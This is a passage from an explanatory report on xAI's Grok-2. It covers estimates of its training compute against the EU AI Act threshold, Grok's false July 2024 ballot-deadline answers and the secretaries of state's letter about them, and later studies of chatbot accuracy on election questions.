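The assumed 40% utilisation is also uncertain, because it was not measured at xAI. The Information, citing a person who had seen an internal memo, reported that xAI later achieved only about 11% across around 500,000 chips. At that rate, 8,000 chips would have needed more than a year to reach Epoch's compute estimate. However, the later rate is weak evidence about Grok-2's training, because much larger fleets are harder to use efficiently.

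### Working backwards from Grok 3

Another way to estimate Grok-2's training compute is to divide Grok 3's by the ratio between the two. Tom's Hardware reported a post in which Musk said Grok 3's main training run had ten times the compute of Grok-2's. R&D World also gives a ratio of ten, along with Musk's remark that the real value was closer to 15, but says the ratio compares xAI's new supercomputer with its previous one.

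The estimate for Grok-2 depends considerably on the assumed ratio of Grok 3's training compute to Grok-2's. Dividing Epoch's 4.6×10^26 FLOP for Grok 3 by 15 gives 3.1×10^25 for Grok-2, almost exactly Epoch's estimate. Dividing by ten gives 4.6×10^25, about 50% higher. R&D World also reports that Grok 3 used around 200 million GPU-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is 2.9×10^26 FLOP, which would put Grok-2 at 2.9×10^25 with a ratio of ten and 1.9×10^25 with a ratio of 15.

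The close match between Epoch's two estimates and Musk's ratio of 15 is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it looks. Epoch appears to have relied on statements from xAI and Musk for both models, and if it used the ratio to produce either estimate, the match was inevitable. The ratio also may not describe training compute. Colossus opened with 100,000 chips, about 15 times Musk's figure of 6,500 "effective" chips, so Musk may have been comparing the number of chips without accounting for how long each run lasted.

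### What the published weights add

The published weights show the model's size, which allows a partial check of the compute estimate. If Grok-2 used all of its roughly 268 billion parameters for every token, the formula for counting operations implies that xAI trained it on about 19 trillion tokens. That figure is quite believable, since it is only somewhat more than the 15.6 trillion used for Llama 3.1 405B.

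But many large models, including Grok-1, are mixtures of experts, which divide some of their parameters into groups called experts and use only some of those groups for each token. Only the active parameters count in the formula, and xAI's download page does not list how many Grok-2 has. If half of its parameters were active, Epoch's estimate would imply 37 trillion training tokens, and if a quarter were, 75 trillion. Totals that large would be surprising for a model trained in early 2024, even if xAI used some of the text more than once. A small active share would therefore suggest that Epoch's estimate is too high.

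### The European Union's threshold

The exact figure matters legally because the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and treats it as a possible source of systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but can try to persuade the Commission that the model does not pose such a risk.

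Epoch found 33 publicly disclosed models that had probably reached the threshold, including Grok-2, and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. It estimates Grok-2's training compute at three times the threshold, so if that estimate is three times too high, the model only just reached it.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, a year after Grok-2's release. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, developers of models already on the EU market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

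## The secretaries of state's letter on wrong ballot deadlines

Neither the Arena nor xAI's benchmarks tested whether Grok gave correct answers about current election rules. In July 2024, Grok falsely said that ballot deadlines had passed in nine states, when none had. Five secretaries of state complained to Musk, and X later added a link to an official voting website above Grok's answers about elections. The false answer probably came from Grok-1.5, which Grok-2 replaced that August. Later Grok models still made many mistakes about elections, as did several competitors.

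### The false answer

President Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race on 21 July 2024 and endorsed Vice President Kamala Harris. Many people then asked whether the Democrats still had time to put a new candidate on the ballot. Within hours, users of several social media platforms were sharing an answer from Grok. According to the officials' letter, the answer began, "The ballot deadline has passed for several states for the 2024 election", and then listed Alabama, Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Washington (Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024).

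If this had been true, Harris could not have taken Biden's place on the ballot in states with 138 of the 538 electoral votes. But the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, explained that the Democrats had not yet formally nominated Biden, so nothing prevented Harris from appearing on the ballot once the party nominated her.

The officials wrote that upcoming deadlines in all nine states would allow changes to the candidates for president and vice president. Pennsylvania, for example, had until 27 August, 37 days after Biden withdrew, to send its counties the candidates' names, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Al Schmidt is putting pressure on Elon Musk to do more*.

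Some press reports went further than the answer quoted in the letter. Axios' *Musk's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, secretaries of state say* reported that Grok had told users Harris had missed the deadline and was ineligible in the nine states. The quoted answer does not name a candidate, although readers that week would easily have drawn this conclusion. Some readers could also have taken the vague phrase "ballot deadline" to mean the deadline for registering or requesting a mail ballot, and concluded that they could no longer vote.

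### What the officials wrote

Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, led the effort. Jocelyn Benson of Michigan, Maggie Toulouse Oliver of New Mexico, Al Schmidt of Pennsylvania and Steve Hobbs of Washington signed the letter with him. The secretaries of state of Alabama, Indiana, Ohio and Texas did not sign, according to the Associated Press story *5 U.S. states push Elon Musk to fix Grok* (Fernando, 2024).

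X had corrected the answer on 31 July, five days before the date of the letter, so the officials were mainly asking for a safeguard against future mistakes. They wanted X to send Grok users who asked about US elections to CanIVote.org, a website run by the National Association of Secretaries of State. OpenAI had already partnered with the association, and ChatGPT directed users with election questions to the site. The officials also reminded Musk of his November 2022 post saying that the platform needed to become "by far the most accurate source of information about the world".

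The secretaries conceded that people should expect errors from any chatbot based on a large language model. They also acknowledged that only paying subscribers could use Grok and that it carried a disclaimer asking them to verify its answers. But neither safeguard helped much once subscribers had copied the wrong deadlines into their own posts, which anyone could read. Many of those readers probably never saw the disclaimer.

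The letter is strong evidence of what Grok answered and why the answer was wrong. The officials quoted the answer, and each of them oversaw elections in one of the states on Grok's list. They offered much less evidence about how many people saw it. They wrote that the shared posts had reached millions of people, but they cited no view counts and identified no individual posts. They also wrote that the false information had "impacted" their 37 million constituents. That number is close to the total population of their five states, so it cannot be a count of people who saw the answer.

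The officials claimed only that posts repeating Grok's answer had reached millions of people, but news coverage made the claim sound stronger. The Washington Post's first report, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, said Grok had shared false information "with millions of users", and The Decoder's *X's Grok now sends users to vote.gov* (2024) used similar wording. If the officials' estimate is right, most of those people would have seen the posts without using Grok.

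The officials also did not report how often Grok gave the false answer. They wrote that it continued to do so for more than a week, until the correction on 31 July, but described no systematic test. A chatbot can answer the same question differently at different times, so some users may have received a correct answer during those ten days.

### X's response

Simon told the Washington Post that X's initial reaction amounted to a "shoulder shrug", according to Axios, and The Decoder quoted him as calling the company "dismissive and detached". X did not respond to requests for comment from Axios or the Associated Press, so their reports contain only the officials' account.

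On 21 August, 16 days after the letter, X's head of government affairs for the United States and Canada told Simon's office that the company had changed Grok. *Secretaries of State Welcome Changes to X's AI Search Assistant* (Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024) said that Grok would now direct people to Vote.gov if their questions contained election-related terms. *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot* (Fernando, 2024) reported on 26 August that the new notice recommended Vote.gov for "accurate and up-to-date information" about the 2024 elections.

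X chose Vote.gov instead of the website the officials had asked for. The federal government owns Vote.gov and runs it with two federal agencies, one for election administration and one for cybersecurity. The difference mattered little because the officials called both sites trustworthy.

More importantly, Grok still answered the question below the notice, so a user could see a link to reliable information followed by a false deadline. The change did even less about shared posts, the officials' main concern, because anyone taking a screenshot could leave the notice out. Whether the notice appeared also depended on the question's wording, so "Can Harris still replace Biden?", which contains no obvious election term, might not have triggered it.

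The officials nevertheless wrote that they appreciated X's action and hoped for further improvements. The Brennan Center had argued earlier that links to authoritative websites were far from enough, but it considered them an important difference between X and other technology companies.

Simon's office made a more serious accusation when it announced the change, writing that X had delayed the correction for ten days "even after it learned" that the information was false. But the ten days began on 21 July, when Grok's answer first spread, so X could have known about the error throughout only if someone had alerted it almost immediately. Neither the announcement nor the letter specifies when X found out, so the evidence that the error lasted ten days is stronger than the evidence that X refused to correct it for that long.

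### Which model was responsible

The officials complained about the chatbot and did not name a model. The model was probably Grok-1.5, because Grok-2 came out 13 days after the correction. xAI could have been testing an early version of Grok-2 on some X users in July, but none of the reports about the false answer mention such a test. The case is therefore evidence about Grok as a service and probably about Grok-1.5, but not about Grok-2's accuracy.

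The Vote.gov notice appeared after Grok-2's launch, at about the time the full model was reaching subscribers. X probably added it separately from the model, since it had fixed wording and appeared in response to particular terms. The timing therefore does not show that Grok-2 was more accurate about election law than Grok-1.5.

### Possible causes of the error

The officials did not explain why Grok gave the false answer, and X did not comment publicly. One plausible cause is Grok's use of posts from X. The Decoder described several earlier cases in which Grok's news feature, launched in April 2024, turned users' jokes into news. During a solar eclipse, Grok produced a story about experts baffled by the sun's "disappearance". After an earthquake, it produced one about New York's mayor sending police to "shoot" the earthquake.

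False claims about the ballot were circulating on X in July. The Oversight Project, part of the conservative Heritage Foundation, posted a memo about possible lawsuits in some states if Biden did not run. Other social media users claimed that Biden could not remove his name from the ballot in Wisconsin or Nevada, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Grok may have found posts like these and presented their claims as fact.

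Those posts cannot fully explain the answer, because neither Wisconsin nor Nevada was on Grok's list. The model may have given earlier deadlines, such as those for the primaries, in place of the general-election ones, or generated a plausible but false list. Retrieval could also have prolonged the error if the system found X posts sharing Grok's answer and used them to support the same answer again. All of these explanations are inferences.

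### Later tests of Grok

The test most relevant to Grok-2 took place on election night, 5 November 2024, when the technology news site TechCrunch asked several chatbots who had won important states. Inside Telecom's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Spreads US Election Results Misinformation* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined to answer, while Grok incorrectly said Donald Trump had won Ohio. Trump later did win Ohio, so Grok's mistake was presumably announcing the result too early. The report does not name the model, but it was probably Grok-2 or Grok-2 mini.

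This small test covered election results rather than voting rules, but it suggests that the Vote.gov notice had not made Grok as cautious as its competitors. A model can easily give wrong answers on election night if it treats predictions or users' premature claims as results, and declining to answer avoids that risk.

In late 2025, Grok told an X user, "I believe Donald Trump won the 2020 election", and cited supposed irregularities in the vote. Holyrood's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot falsely claims Trump won* credits NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, with first reporting the answer. By then xAI had released Grok 4. A single reply shows that the chatbot could still make a serious false claim about an election, but not how often it did.

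In one of two larger 2026 studies that measured error rates, Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on news topics. Nearly 52% of Grok's answers about elections contained at least one factual error, compared with nearly 36% for the four chatbots together, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a Bloomberg story. If each chatbot answered the same number of election questions, the other three had an average error rate of about 31%.

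Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, built with advice from experts in foreign affairs and geopolitics. The model's mistakes could have raised or lowered the error rates. The Star's report also omits which version of Grok was tested and how many questions concerned voting procedures, so the 52% is not an error rate for deadlines.

A study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation and extremism, is more informative about voting rules. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested Grok 4.3 and five other models in June 2026. After consulting current and former election officials, they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states and asked each question once in English and once in Spanish. Five of the states, Michigan, Minnesota, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Texas, were among those for which Grok gave wrong ballot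 deadlines in 2024.

The researchers first compiled correct answers from official sources. An AI model then looked for possible errors in the responses, and seven human analysts made the final judgements. To count as accurate and complete, a response had to be current and include what a voter needed to act on it. These are the shares that passed:

| Model | Developer | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
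| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 84% | Below 64% |
| **Grok 4.3** | **xAI** | **66%** | **About 56%** |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 64% | About 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | About 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 61% | 38% |

Grok 4.3 therefore fell short on about 51 of its 150 English questions. Not all of these answers were false. Across all six models, 16% of English responses were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. With 150 questions, chance could move Grok's score by about eight points in either direction. Its lead over Claude, DeepSeek and Muse Spark is too small to be meaningful, but its 23-point deficit against GPT-5.5 is large enough to be.

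Some of the errors involved deadlines. Arizona lets voters confirm their identity if officials cannot match the signature on a mail ballot. The deadline for 2026 was five calendar days after the election, but every model except Gemini gave an outdated deadline of five business days. For the election on 3 November, the correct deadline was 8 November, while the outdated rule would have put it at 10 November. A voter who trusted the wrong answer could have acted two days late, and the ballot might not have counted.

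Grok did much better with misleading questions. De la Fuente and colleagues also wrote five questions per state that contained false or disputed claims about topics such as voting machines and non-citizen voting. The six models refuted the claim in 91% of their English responses. Grok directed users to reliable sources more than 90% of the time and was the only model to refute a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. An AI model graded the responses, and analysts checked 5% of them. The results suggest that Grok's false answer about the 2020 election was not typical of Grok 4.3, but the researchers did not test long conversations, in which users might push a model to agree with them.

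The study is also an imperfect test of the chatbot on X. The researchers sent their questions to Grok 4.3 through a service for developers, with web search turned on, so the model may not have had the same instructions, safeguards or search results as the chatbot on X. None of the models cited a post on X, but such posts could still have caused the 2024 error, because the chatbot on X may search them more often. The researchers chose states because they had recent rule changes or election disputes, so the error rates may be higher than they would be for the whole country.

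Other tests of voting information before the 2026 midterms left out Grok. States United's *AI and Elections* covered only ChatGPT and Google AI, and the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the seven chatbots' answers in October were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.
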